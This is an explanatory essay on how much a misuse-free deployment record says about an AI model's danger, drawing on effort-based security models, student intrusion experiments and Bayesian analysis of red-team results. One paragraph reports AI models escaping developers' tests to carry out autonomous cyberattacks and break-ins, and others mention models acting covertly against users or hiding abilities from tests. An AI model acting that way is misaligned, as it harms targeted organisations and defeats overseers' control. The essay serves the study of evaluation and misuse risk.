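# What an incident-free AI record shows when attackers' effort is limited and growing

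## What an incident-free record does and does not show

An AI model on public release has many users, and a few of them will want to do harm with it, such as breaking into computer networks, defrauding people or, in the cases that worry governments most, making weapons. Developers test for such misuse before release. After release, what people actually do with the model provides a different kind of evidence. If nobody has observed serious harm caused with the model over some period of deployment, it has a *clean record* for that period. People may naturally conclude that a model with a clean record for a year is safe.

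That reasoning skips several steps. A dangerous model does not produce an incident by itself, and before one enters the record all of the following must hold:

1. The model has the ability that the harm calls for.
2. Somebody wants to cause the harm.
3. That person puts in enough effort, with good enough methods, to get the ability out of the model and use it.
4. The defences fail. These include the model's trained refusals, the developer's filters and account monitoring, and whatever protects the target.
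5. Somebody notices the result and traces it to the model.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) covers much of the same ground with three questions about whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose, how well it does so, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. A clean record is evidence about actual use. It shows that at least one condition in the list failed, but not which one. This matters for predicting future misuse because a finished model that lacks an ability will continue to lack it until someone adds something, while a shortage of skilled attackers may end quickly.

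Suppose a company releases a model, and over the next year a hundred amateurs try to use it to shut down a large organisation's computers. Each spends a few evenings typing requests into the ordinary chat window, gets nowhere and gives up. No expert tries, and the year ends without an incident. The model may lack the ability to do this, in which case an expert would have failed too. Or it may have the ability, but only someone who can divide the job into parts, connect the right tools and recognise a nearly correct answer could bring it out. The amateurs would have failed in either case, so the record doesn't show which is true.

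### What a model can do and what people have got it to do

An AI model can have an ability that a hundred people fail to find, because its developers don't write in its abilities the way programmers write features into ordinary software. A model consists of billions of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, it is therefore not always clear what a model can do or how much skill it takes to bring an ability out. People learn this largely by trial and error.

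*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show an ability it has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. An experimenter can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, connect it to tools such as a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, or set several copies of the model to criticise one another. According to research AISI cites, the gains can match those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

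Much of this work goes into a *scaffold* (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, check the result and try again. *Fine-tuning*, unlike scaffolding, changes the model's parameters. It is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data, and it can sharpen a skill or remove trained refusals. With enough new data, fine-tuning teaches the model a new ability rather than revealing one it already had. The boundary is hard to place, but it hardly matters for estimating risk, since the attacker ends up with the ability either way.

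Who can use these methods depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor and filter requests and cut off users. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that once the files are released, the developer can't recall them or monitor what people do with them. An open-weight model can therefore have a clean record even though its developer can't see how it is being used and other people may be modifying it.

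*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard philosophical distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully showing it. On its account, a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Tests and records show only performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies to only one testing configuration unless it states how the testers elicited the ability. "The model cannot do this" usually means "nobody has got it to do this with the methods used so far". In the example, those methods amount to a few evenings at a chat window.

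### Why failures set no ceiling

A model that completes a task once has shown that it can do that task, even if it fails later. But a failure shows only that one approach did not work, and the range of possible prompts, tools and training methods is far too wide to search completely. A test result is therefore a *lower bound* on ability, meaning that the model can do at least what it did in the test, and possibly a good deal more.

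The lower bound from a test of a model's ability has sometimes been far below the true level. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first result had understated the model's ability on these flaws by a factor of twenty. More recently, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison of publicly ranked scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks, in which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of the tasks depending on the scaffold.

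The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that test results depend heavily on the examples and prompts chosen, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that more than a hundred conference participants discussed, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that developers and users often discover unexpected abilities only after release.

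A successful test sets a lower bound on a model's capability only for the task tested and under the conditions of the test, and real attacks are messier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that systems often perform impressively in controlled settings and worse outside them, so a model that passes a laboratory exercise may still be of little use to a criminal.

The other qualification concerns the lack of an upper bound on a model's abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot provide one unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. But misuse is easier to assess than a model pursuing its own goals. Barnett and Thiergart observe that an evaluator worried about misuse needs to know only what human attackers could get the model to do. Testers who are reliably better than attackers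 at eliciting abilities could therefore establish a working upper bound by trying hard to elicit an ability and failing. Access to a version without safety training, or permission to fine-tune the model, might give them the necessary advantage. Barnett and Thiergart think this is feasible in principle but well beyond current practice. They expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and note that the advantage almost disappears once attackers have the model's parameters.

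A clean record is weaker evidence than a good test in most respects, because nobody designed it, nobody wrote down the failed attempts, and the attackers' skill is mostly guesswork. Its advantage is that it involves actual attackers with actual motives, so the observer doesn't have to imagine what they might want. People have been bad at predicting this. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The actual threat turned out to be criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

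An incident-free record may also be wrong, because an incident counts only if somebody notices it and connects it with the model. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack, according to the newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same newsletter reports that Anthropic's Claude models had carried out break-ins from as early as April, which the company discovered only when it went looking in July. These cases involved no criminals. The models had escaped from their developers' own tests, and a developer is better placed than most to find out what its model did. Incidents involving an open-weight model on a private machine are harder to detect and trace to the model.

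Goldstein and Sastry add that undetected misuse may differ systematically from detected misuse, which would bias the record. The bias would likely make the record look more reassuring than it should, since attackers skilled enough to succeed are probably also better at staying hidden. In the example, experts may have tried without being caught.

### Two ways to misread the record

Treating the year without incidents as proof of safety assumes that the missing condition was ability, when in the example it could just as well have been skill. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, offers a subtler version of this reassurance. Alexander is encouraged that most bioterrorists are incompetent. In the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it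 makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack would alarm governments in time. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that attempts are so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be none in the interval. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly.

The objection seems stronger than the answer. Past failures show what attackers could do with their own skill, but a capable model might supply the skill they lacked. Once attackers have that help, the old record is little reason for reassurance. The remaining hope is for an early and limited warning, but that depends on how often people try, and a list of past failures is weak evidence of that.

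The hundred failures are evidence about the model, even though an expert might have succeeded. If the model had given a workable plan to anyone who asked plainly, some of the hundred amateurs would very probably have obtained it and used it, so the record is good evidence that the model is not dangerous in this most open way. The record is also a fair guide to how the next amateur with the same tools will do. It is much weaker evidence about what an expert could do, though not worthless, because each of the hundred attempts had some chance of eliciting a barely hidden ability by luck.

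A gap in the evidence is not evidence of danger either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about tests, whose gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. If every clean record is dismissed because a better attacker is always conceivable, experience can never count in a model's favour. How much a year without incidents should change an estimate of the danger depends on how likely such a year would have been if the model were dangerous.

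The value of a clean record depends on how much effort attackers have already spent and on what happens when that effort rises. The length of the record is a poor measure of past effort, because attackers may try hard in one year and not at all in another. Effort could rise because an expert takes an interest, or because amateurs get a scaffold that only an expert could have built the year before. Goldstein and Sastry call this the problem of projection: observed use may not carry over to the future, because intentions and capabilities change.

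Judgements formed in a quiet period can soon need review. After a run of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert (2026) described that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise. In the invented case, the same hundred people could return the next year with better tools, and one could succeed against an unchanged model.

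## Counting attackers' effort instead of elapsed time

Reliability engineers judge a machine by its record of failures. They treat failures as random events in time and estimate, for instance, the probability that a program will run for a thousand hours without one. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* whether similar methods could measure how well a computer system resists deliberate attack. Official security ratings at the time graded a system's built-in safeguards, and a higher rating did not guarantee fewer break-ins.

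Elapsed time is a poor measure of security. Ordinary use tests a program's reliability continuously, because any input may trigger a hidden fault, but it does little to test resistance to attack. If nobody attacks a weak system, it can run for years without a *breach*, an event in which its security fails. Reliability engineers already knew a version of this problem. A nuclear reactor's emergency protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so they may count its failures per demand instead of per year. Otherwise a bad system could look good merely because it was rarely needed.

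Littlewood and colleagues use attackers' effort in place of the time that reliability engineers use. Effort includes money, hours, experience, ability and preparation away from the target. If someone practises for six months on another system and then breaks in within ten minutes, the six months count as effort. A bribe is an extreme case because the attacker spends everything at once, and the chance of success depends on the size of the offer.

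For an AI model, the breach is the first serious incident that attackers use it to cause. The size of a clean record is the effort they have spent without causing one.

### The security function and the hazard

Nobody knows beforehand how much effort the first breach will take. Littlewood and colleagues treat that amount, E, as a random quantity and describe it with three functions:

- The *security function* is the probability that attackers can spend a given effort e without causing a breach: R(e) = P(E > e).
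- The *density* shows at which levels of effort the first breach is most likely to come. It is the rate at which the security function falls: f(e) = −R′(e).
- The *hazard* is the chance, per unit of effort, that the next bit of effort causes the first breach, given that all the effort so far has failed: h(e) = f(e)/R(e).

Three hypothetical systems each have a 90% chance of withstanding 1,000 hours of attack. System A has an 81% chance of withstanding 2,000 hours, so if it survives the first thousand, its risk of falling in the next thousand is still 10%. System B has an 87% chance of withstanding 2,000 hours, so its risk drops to about 3%. System C has a 72% chance, so its risk doubles to 20%. If all three survive the first 1,000 hours, they will have the same clean record, so the record alone can't show whether a system's risk will hold steady, fall or rise.

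A system's owner usually wants to know the chance of a breach over a period of time, such as the next year. Littlewood and colleagues model this with two random processes, one relating breaches to effort and the other relating effort to time. Suppose attackers spend 100 hours a month on a system and each hour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The monthly risk is about 1%. If they increase their effort to 1,000 hours a month, the risk rises to nearly 10%, although the system is as strong as before.

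The 1993 paper deals only with breaches as a function of effort, because data on how effort varies over time were hard to get and because it seemed more natural to treat resistance as a property of the system and the amount of attack as a property of its surroundings. A forecast for a deployed AI model needs to cover both how breaches depend on effort and how effort varies over time, because attackers' budgets and tools keep changing while the model is in use.

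### How the hazard changes as attackers work

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, λ. The security function is then R(e) = exp(−λe), and failed attempts don't change the chance that the next one succeeds. This assumption is often plausible for software faults, since ordinary users, unlike attackers, don't choose their inputs in order to trigger one.

A sensible attacker starts with the method that offers the best chance of success for the effort and turns to worse ones as the good ones fail, so the hazard falls. Each of the hundred amateurs probably spent the first evening on the most obvious requests and later evenings on less promising ones. The owner may see a gentler decline than the attacker expects, because attackers sometimes try methods in the wrong order.

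The hazard rises as attackers learn from failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses at random among a fixed number of passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possibilities, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but after 900 failures the next has a 1 in 100 chance. A long clean record is a warning in this case, because one of the remaining passwords must be correct. The attacker could even sell the list of wrong guesses to somebody else. When attackers share what they learn, the hazard from all of them can rise at once. They may also invent methods that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start.

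Pooling many attackers can make the hazard more nearly constant. If a long succession of people each make a little effort and leave, every newcomer starts again with the likeliest methods. The owner then sees much the same mixture of attempts every month, and a constant hazard may be a fair approximation. The approximation is worse if the attackers all have the same ideas, as Littlewood and colleagues expect to some degree, because the hundredth person's first idea may already have failed ninety-nine times. The researchers leave it to experiments to determine whether the rising and falling tendencies cancel out.

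They also doubt that R(e) must eventually reach zero, which would mean that unlimited effort is certain to cause a breach. An attacker could reasonably believe that some chance of failure remains however much effort anyone makes. For an AI model, this remaining chance is naturally read as the probability that the model lacks the ability altogether. Suppose an observer puts that probability at 40% and expects enough effort to bring out the ability in any model that has it. The observer's R(e) then levels off at 0.4, and the hazard falls towards zero as more effort fails.

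Where the curve levels off depends on what counts as an attack on the model. Fine-tuning can add an ability, and an attacker with unlimited money could train a different model from scratch. So a floor above zero makes sense only if building a new system doesn't count as an attack.

### Whether a hundred small attempts equal one large one

Of the questions Littlewood and colleagues leave open, how to add up different attackers' efforts matters most for AI misuse. If each of the hundred amateurs spent 10 hours, the total would be 1,000 hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, an hour here means a fixed amount of effective effort, so an hour of an expert's time would count as several.

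If the attackers are alike and independent, and every hour of effort has the same chance of success, the probability of no incident is exp(−λΣeᵢ), where Σeᵢ is the attackers' total effort. This *cumulative model* depends only on that total. Littlewood and colleagues call the reasoning behind it very naive because it makes many small attacks equivalent to a few large ones.

They take an alternative from the study of hardware, where a part may fail from accumulated small damage or from a single blow that is too hard. The second kind of failure is described by a *threshold model*, in which the system withstands every attack below some level of effort, T, and fails at the first one above it. Since nobody knows T, the probability of no incident is the probability that T lies above the strongest attempt so far. In the example, the strongest attempt is 10 hours, and the other ninety-nine attempts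 of the same size add no evidence about T.

The two models give different predictions for the second year. If another hundred amateurs spend 10 hours each, they are as dangerous as the first hundred under the cumulative model, but harmless under the threshold model, because the AI model has already withstood attempts of that size. If a single group instead spends 500 hours on one attempt, the clean year is fairly good evidence under the cumulative model that the AI model will survive, because it has already survived twice that exposure. Under the threshold model, the clean year shows only that the threshold is above 10 hours, and the new attempt is fifty times larger than any before it.

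Most real attempts probably fall somewhere between the two. The Weibull distribution, which is standard in reliability engineering, can model these cases by raising each attacker's effort to a power k before adding, so that Σeᵢ becomes Σeᵢᵏ. Setting k = 1 gives the cumulative model. With k = 2, the hazard grows steadily during each attempt, and the single 500-hour attempt counts 25 times as much as the whole first year (250,000 against 10,000). As k increases further, the largest attempt dominates the sum and the model approaches a threshold.

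Whether k is large depends on how much effort builds on itself within an attempt. If an attack has many parts, an amateur who solves the first two and gives up may leave nothing for the next person to use, and a hundred such attempts do not add up to a finished attack. If the amateurs had shared every useful prompt and tool, their year would have been closer to a single attempt of 1,000 hours, and the absence of an incident would be much better evidence.

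Duplicated effort makes an incident-free record weaker evidence, even when attackers' total effort is what matters. If a hundred people each spend ten hours trying the same obvious ideas, together they have tested about ten hours' worth of ideas. Repeating a request still provides some evidence because an AI model's answers vary from one run to the next, but it usually provides less than trying a new approach.

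### Why attackers stop

The amount of effort attackers put in during a clean record depends partly on what they hoped to gain. Littlewood and colleagues count money, revenge, curiosity and personal satisfaction as rewards, and subtract losses such as the consequences of getting caught. The balance determines whether an attacker thinks further work is worthwhile. Cryptographers already reasoned this way when they compared the cost of reading protected data with what the data were worth to an attacker.

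An attacker's gain can differ greatly from the victim's loss. A harm that would be terrible for the public but profitable to nobody may attract very little effort, so even a long record without incidents can be weak evidence of safety because it covers few attempts. Fraud is profitable, so an equally long record without fraud would probably cover far more attempts.

One attacker's success also changes the reward for other attackers. Once found, some weaknesses allow many more breaches with little extra effort, so breaches can arrive in clusters. A clean record may therefore end without a gradual increase in trouble beforehand.

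### What happened when students attacked a network

*On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) describes a pilot experiment to see whether anyone could collect the data needed to answer these questions. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) gives the full account.

The experimenters invited final-year computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg to attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using for their normal work. The students had ordinary user accounts and were told not to cooperate with each other. For each attack, they were to report the time and other resources they used and what they gained, while the machines logged their commands. Nobody planted weaknesses in the network. At first the experimenters set no closing date, because they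 feared that a deadline would distort how the students spread their effort.

Of the 22 people at the briefing, 13 later reported at least one attack or breach. In seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days. The counts are rough because the students disagreed about what counted as a single attack or a breach. About two-thirds of the methods were standard ones, which the students generally already knew. Nine students tried the most popular method, and it worked for all nine. So at least in this group, different attackers largely drew on the same few ideas.

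Reward also mattered, but not as the experimenters had planned. Most of the students they consulted said the prize made no difference to what they did. Very few students tried further methods after one or two breaches, and many saw no point in continuing once they controlled the central server. A chart of breaches per week would have made the network look as if it was getting safer, although most of its weaknesses remained and the attackers had lost interest.

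The system's administrator knew about the experiment and still noticed little of it. He took one action that was definitely a response to an attack, and shut the system down a few times because of heavy loads that the attackers may have caused. Outside an experiment, the network's owner might well have believed its record was clean.

Olovsson and colleagues' main disappointment was that they could not reduce effort to a single number. Working hours were the easiest part to count, but some students left out planning time. Others ran programs on many machines at once, or used free software that had taken somebody else a long time to write. The experimenters needed something like effective effort, which counts each resource by how much it helps the attacker, but they had no way to convert an hour of thought, an hour of computing and a ready-made tool into a common unit. Anyone who tries to add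 up the effort spent attacking an AI model has the same difficulty.

Later work found more regularity. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers pass through three phases. Attackers seldom succeed while they are learning about the system, and Jonsson and Olovsson's companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any early breach to luck. Success becomes much more likely once attackers apply standard methods, then rare again when those methods run out and they have to invent new ones. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard would produce.

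The three phases are a hypothesis drawn from students attacking systems with weaknesses that standard methods could find. If it holds more widely, the record of the hundred amateurs is weaker evidence of security. Ten hours each may have been just enough for them to go through the learning phase separately, without anyone reaching the phase in which attacks succeed. One person with 1,000 hours would have gone through the learning phase only once. A record made by experienced attackers who have exhausted the standard methods would be considerably stronger evidence, at least until someone publishes a new method that works and others can use it.

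### The quiet period after a release

Software makers expect to hear about most bugs early. Users run into the easy ones first, the maker fixes them, and the rate of discovery drops. If security flaws followed this pattern, a program would be in most danger right after release. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, tested this on 700 releases of 38 widely used products, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs. For each release, they compared the time from release to the first publicly disclosed exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second.

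In 431 of the 700 releases (62%), the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. Clark and colleagues call this the *honeymoon effect*. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 for all releases and 1.8 for major releases.

The effect is more moderate than the name suggests. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, about half of all releases would have a longer first wait, and the median ratio would be about 1. The actual share ranged by year from 49% to 71%, and the 700 releases are not independent cases, because many are successive versions of the same program. Still, discoveries tended to come more slowly at the start, when they were usually expected to come fastest.

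The findings about old code bear more directly on clean records. Of the first flaws found in a release, 77% also affected earlier versions of the program, so they had gone without public discovery for at least one whole version. Of the flaws in Windows Vista, 61% came from earlier versions of Windows, and some dated from Windows 2000, which was seven years older. The code had a clean record on those flaws for years while containing them.

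Clark and colleagues conclude that early in a program's life, attackers' familiarity with it matters more than the quality of the code. Their evidence is that the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release as when it lay in old code, which attackers had had time to study. They suggest that a second flaw may follow quickly because it resembles the first, because the tools and methods that found the first make it easier to find, or because the first discovery attracts more attackers.

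Of these explanations, similar flaws and better tools raise the hazard per unit of effort, while a crowd of new attackers raises the amount of effort and may leave the hazard per unit unchanged. The study measures waits in days, so it cannot separate these two effects. It also uses dates of public disclosure, so it would miss an attacker who found a flaw and kept it secret.

Clark, Blaze and Smith's *Blood in the Water* looks for honeymoons outside ordinary software. One case is the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a set of rules for secure communication between computers. After a long quiet period, a researcher published an attack on it in 1995, and four new attacks followed in 1996 and four more in 1997. The protocol was short and public, so secrecy cannot explain the delay. The paper describes its analysis as cursory, and a few well-known cases cannot show how common the pattern is.

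A new AI model may well have a honeymoon too, so the first months of its clean record may partly reflect attackers' inexperience with it. If the model closely resembles its predecessor, attackers may be able to reuse their prompts and scaffolds, which could shorten the honeymoon.

### Limits of the numbers

Researchers have had little chance to check effort-based measures against real attacks on systems in service. Successful attacks on any one system are usually few, victims may not notice them, and attackers do not report how much effort they spent. In *A Framework for Security Metrics Based on Operational System Attributes*, Jonsson and Pirzadeh accept that the Chalmers experiments showed that effort can be measured in principle, in that simplified case as the average time an attacker needed to break in. But they add that such a figure reflects only the security of that system when it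 was measured. Nobody had yet shown how to use one to predict the security of similar systems.

Littlewood and colleagues were just as cautious about their own proposal, and thought they were far from a theory that could assign numbers to particular systems. They advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. A similar lack of data had already hampered attempts to prove that software was extremely reliable. The AI misuse that most worries governments presents the same problem. With no incidents to count, there is no direct way to estimate λ, and any precise value for it would come mostly from assumptions.

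The criticism weakens the case against counting time much less. Even without a value for λ, we can see that a year without attackers is not a test. The distinction between total effort and the strongest attempt also still matters, because it affects what people should find out about a record before they rely on it. A developer who knows of a thousand small attempts and no large one has learned something useful, even if they can't turn it into a probability.

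AI models are also easier to experiment on than a university network in daily use. Testers can attack identical copies of a model as often as they like, stop each attempt at a chosen budget, and count the computation it used. They can therefore measure part of the relation between effort and success without waiting for data from criminal attacks, although attackers' skill and motives remain as hard to measure as they were in Gothenburg.

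## How strongly a clean record argues for safety

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety the less likely a dangerous model would be to produce it. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the record should change the estimated probability that the model is dangerous. It starts from the odds of danger, which are the probability that the model is dangerous divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the *likelihood ratio* gives the new odds. The ratio is the probability of the record if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio near 0 lowers it almost to zero.

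Let q₁ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and somebody notices, if the model is dangerous, and let q₀ be the same chance if it is not. (q₀ can be above zero, because investigators may blame a model for an attack that owed nothing to it.) Each attempt leaves the record clean with probability 1 − q₁ in the first case and 1 − q₀ in the second. For n independent attempts these probabilities multiply, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record is

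[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives this formula for red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker and try to get harmful output from a model. A clean result on such a test is much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. In one of Kaur's examples, an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. The testers send 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, and get no harmful answers. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, which would lower the estimated probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to only about 44%. If both harm rates were ten times higher, the same result would lower it to about 7%.

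Kaur also shows that a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however many times the testers repeat it. In deployment, the two success rates are most likely to be equal when both are close to zero. If a developer's filter stops every request on some topic, the record stays clean whether or not the model behind the filter is dangerous.

Kaur's formula is about tests, so applying it to a deployment record extends it. Testers know n, and they can estimate q₁ by running their procedure on a model known to have the ability. For a deployed model, nobody has a full count of attackers' attempts, and estimating q₁ the same way would require releasing a dangerous model. Figures for deployment therefore rest on guesses about q₁ and n, but they still show which facts about a record matter most.

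### Two hundred amateurs and five experts

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can help people shut down a large organisation's computers. Only a dangerous model could cause such an incident, so q₀ = 0. If the model is dangerous, each amateur attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident that somebody notices, and each expert attempt has a 1 in 20 chance. The table shows the observer's estimate after different clean records.

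| Attempts without an incident | q₁ | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 20% |
| 200 by amateurs, with half of successes unnoticed | 0.0005 | 0.90 | 18.4% |
| 200 by amateurs | 0.001 | 0.82 | 17.0% |
| 5 by experts | 0.05 | 0.77 | 16.2% |
| 200 by experts | 0.05 | 0.00004 | about 0.001% |

On these assumptions, one expert attempt counts as much as 51 amateur attempts, so five failed expert attempts are slightly better evidence of safety than two hundred failed amateur ones. Anyone judging a clean record should therefore first find out whether any experts have tried, because the total number of attempts is not very informative without that.

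Whether 17% is low enough depends on the stakes. Kaur sets the threshold by comparing the harm of deploying an unsafe model with the harm of an unnecessary delay. If the first is a hundred times the second, deployment makes sense only when the odds of danger are below 1 in 100. Getting there from 20% would take 63 clean expert attempts or about 3,200 clean amateur ones.

The last row of the table is too optimistic because it assumes that experts have a 1 in 20 chance against every dangerous model. Suppose that a tenth of the observer's 20% is for an ability that none of these experts' methods can bring out, perhaps because it takes a kind of retraining that nobody has tried. All 200 attempts would fail against such a model, so the estimate could not fall below about 2.4%, even with more attempts using the same methods.

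### Attempts that share methods

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. Attackers who use the same method tend to fail together, or to succeed together as the students in Gothenburg did, so their attempts are not independent.

Kaur borrows a correction from survey statistics. If attempts come in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of attempts is n divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the two hundred amateurs got their prompts from eight online forums, 25 people to a forum, with a correlation of only 0.1. They would count as 59 independent attempts, and the estimate would fall from 20% to 19.1% rather than to 17.0%. If everyone on a forum had the same result, the two hundred would count as eight attempts, and the estimate would be 19.9%. Kaur calls the correction a first-order approximation, but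 correlation within groups always makes a clean record weaker evidence.

The strength of a clean record also depends on what counts as one attempt. An expert may send a hundred requests, choosing each one based on the last answer. Kaur treats the whole campaign as one trial and warns that counting the requests separately is the easiest way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour. The same problem arises in deployment. If a developer reports that it blocked a million harmful requests, readers can't tell from the number alone whether the requests came from a few persistent people or from a crowd copying one another.

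### The rule of three

An observer who doesn't trust any prior can still get an upper bound from a clean record. If n independent attempts cause no incident, then with 95% confidence the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the success rate that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record. The solution is p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

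For 520 clean prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For the two hundred amateurs, it is 1.5%, fifteen times the success rate in the worked example. So their failures could not have ruled out a model that was much easier to misuse than the one in the example.

The rule also works per unit of effort: if the hazard is constant and attackers spend E hours without causing an incident, the hazard is below about 3/E per hour. If a hundred amateurs spend 1,000 hours between them without causing one, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or about 3% for the next ten-hour attempt. But a hazard that high would make an incident 95% likely in another 1,000 hours, so the bound alone can't rule out an incident in a second year with as much attacker effort as the first.

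A clean record is also evidence only about the kind of effort attackers have already made. A thousand hours of amateur attempts don't show what an expert could do in one hour. If the model fails only when a single attempt passes some threshold of effort, those hours don't show what a longer attempt could do either. Kaur illustrates the general point with an extreme case in which all the harm lies in requests that users send constantly but testers almost never send. A clean test then provides no evidence about the harm users will meet. Researchers could check how closely tests resemble real attacks if they had a large collection of real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no public one.

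### What goes unreported

In the worked example, missing half of the successes roughly halved the drop in the estimate. Nobody knows what share of successful AI misuse is missed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definitions. If four in five incidents passed each filter, only about a quarter would pass all six.

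Two of the best-known databases draw mainly on news reports. At the time of that paper, the AI Incident Database, which relies on contributors' submissions, held 1,460 incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held 9,218. It uses language models to sort the news and often records the same event several times. Richards, Benn and Zilka write in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, almost all of them through English-language reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of whether companies disclose AI risks to investors, adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

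Recorded incidents can fall far short of actual ones. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. For 2024, they found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database, but they estimated from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use that there were about 2.4 million such conversations. The estimate applies one company's data to the whole industry, and bad replies in private chats are especially hard for outsiders to see, so the ratio would be a poor guide to the under-reporting of incidents involving cyberattacks or weapons.

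Large attacks are easier to notice, and Mengesha and colleagues expect acute, dramatic harms to enter the databases most often. When misuse is deliberate, tracing the harm to a model is probably harder than noticing it. Investigators may find a break-in without learning which AI system the attacker used, if any. Mengesha and colleagues also note that authorities may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. European and Californian laws require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities but don't require publication, so regulators may know of incidents that are missing from the public record.

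Developers hold some of the missing evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched public posts on X for cases of AI systems acting covertly against their users' wishes. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, and that outsiders can't tell how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data. Developers of open-weight models mostly lack such data.

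Under-reporting matters most when the record is already weak. Even if half of any successes among the two hundred expert attempts went unnoticed, the estimate would still fall to about 0.2%. A kind of success that nobody ever notices would be more serious, because no number of attempts could make up for it.

### The argument from wide use

Kaur's least encouraging results concern rare harms. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 10,000, and an acceptable one does so half as often, it takes about 46,000 prompts without a harmful answer to shift the odds tenfold toward the acceptable model. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts. A popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and some people see those users' experience as substantial evidence of safety.

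In his April 2026 Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert argues from the history of open-weight models. He recalls that people called such models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2's parameters in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both waves of alarm passed. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor observed in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many risks widely predicted as imminent, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised. They added that other harms, such as "AI psychosis", had taken most observers by surprise.

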